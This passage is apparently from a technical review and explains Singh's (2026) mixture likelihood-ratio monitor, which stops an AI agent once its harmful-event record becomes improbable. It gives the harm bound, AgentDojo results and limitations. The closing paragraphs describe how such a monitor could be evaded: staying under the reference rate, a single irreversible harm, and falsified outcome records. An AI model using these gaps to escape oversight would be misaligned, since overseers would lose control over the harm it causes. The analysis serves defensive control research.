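Another kind of guarantee limits harm directly, without predicting normal behaviour in detail. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an agent permitted to carry out up to H tasks. After each task, a monitor records whether a harmful event occurred. If the record becomes too improbable for a healthy agent, the monitor permanently revokes the permission. A one-off approval can't guarantee this because it doesn't limit what happens after the checking ends.

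The operator first chooses a reference rate p₀, which must be at least as high as the rate of harmful events in normal operation. After t tasks with K harmful events, the monitor asks how many times more probable this record would be if the true rate were some higher value r:

(r/p₀)ᴷ × ((1−r)/(1−p₀))ᵗ⁻ᴷ.

It calculates this likelihood ratio for H values of r, evenly spaced between p₀ and 1, and averages the H ratios to get the mixture, M. The monitor stops the agent when M reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated probability of ever stopping a healthy agent.

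In normal operation, M starts at 1 and its expected value never rises. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. The tasks don't have to be independent, which removes one of the difficulties Xie describes.

The limit on harm comes from the same formula. As long as the agent is running, M is below 1/α, so none of the H ratios can exceed H/α. One of the values of r lies close to the observed rate K/t, and its ratio is roughly e^(tD), where D is the KL divergence between events at the observed rate and at the reference rate. By Pinsker's inequality, D is at least 2(K/t − p₀)². The excess K − p₀t can therefore be at most about √(t log(H/α)/2). Singh's exact bound on the excess is

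√( ½H (log(H/α) + ε) ) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

The final 1 allows for the event that triggers the alarm. The bound holds for every sequence of events, so it applies even to an attacker who knows the rule and can read M at every step.

With a reference rate of 10% and α = 5%, the bound allows about 23 excess events in 100 tasks and about 270 in 10,000. This allowance grows with the square root of the number of tasks, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the allowance per task falls from 23% to under 3%.

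The monitor has to consider many values of r because a single one would act like a fixed CUSUM allowance. Suppose it used only r = 50%, with p₀ = 10%. Each harmful event would then add 1.61 to the log of the ratio and each harmless task would subtract 0.59, which balance at a rate of 27%. At any steady rate between 10% and 27%, the evidence would tend to fall, so the excess could grow in proportion to the number of tasks. In calculations for two simulated robot tasks with H = 100, the worst-case excess was about 14 events with the mixture, compared with 35 and 24 with a single value.

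Singh also tested the monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools in simulated settings such as a bank. The attacker knew the rule and could observe M. Singh ran 48 matched deployments of 24 tasks each.

| | No monitor | Single value of r | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per deployment | 12.00 | 4.71 | 3.81 |

The mixture monitor stopped 45 of the 48 agents under attack, and neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an attack. Because of these stops, agents under the mixture monitor carried out only 12.21 of their 24 tasks on average, which alone explains much of the drop in violations. If the attacker had continued to cause a violation in half of all tasks, stopping after 12.21 tasks would have left about 6.1 violations. The actual average was 3.81, which suggests that the attacker also held back while the agent was running.

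The theorem does not guarantee this result. For 24 tasks, again with a reference rate of 10% and α = 5%, it allows about 11 excess events, nearly the total number of violations without a monitor. The guarantee becomes useful only over much longer deployments.

The bound also depends on the reference rate, p₀, being close to the normal rate. Only harmful events in excess of p₀ count towards it, so if an agent that isn't under attack causes fewer than that, an attacker can make up the difference without it counting. In an earlier AgentDojo test, Singh set p₀ at 16.8%, the upper limit that a small sample of 20 attack-free runs with no violations could support. If the true rate is zero, an attacker could cause four extra events in 24 tasks or about 17 in 100 without exceeding p₀, and this allowance grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

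All events count equally, so the bound doesn't protect against a single irreversible one, such as a large payment to the wrong account. The monitor must also be able to stop the agent permanently, and the outcome records must be true. In the AgentDojo tests, a program checked the final state of the simulated system for violations. Outside a benchmark, someone has to use a source the attacker can't alter to find out after each task whether it did harm. An attacker who could falsify the records could keep M low while doing any amount of harm. The theorem of Bai and colleagues likewise requires that sensor readings not be falsified.
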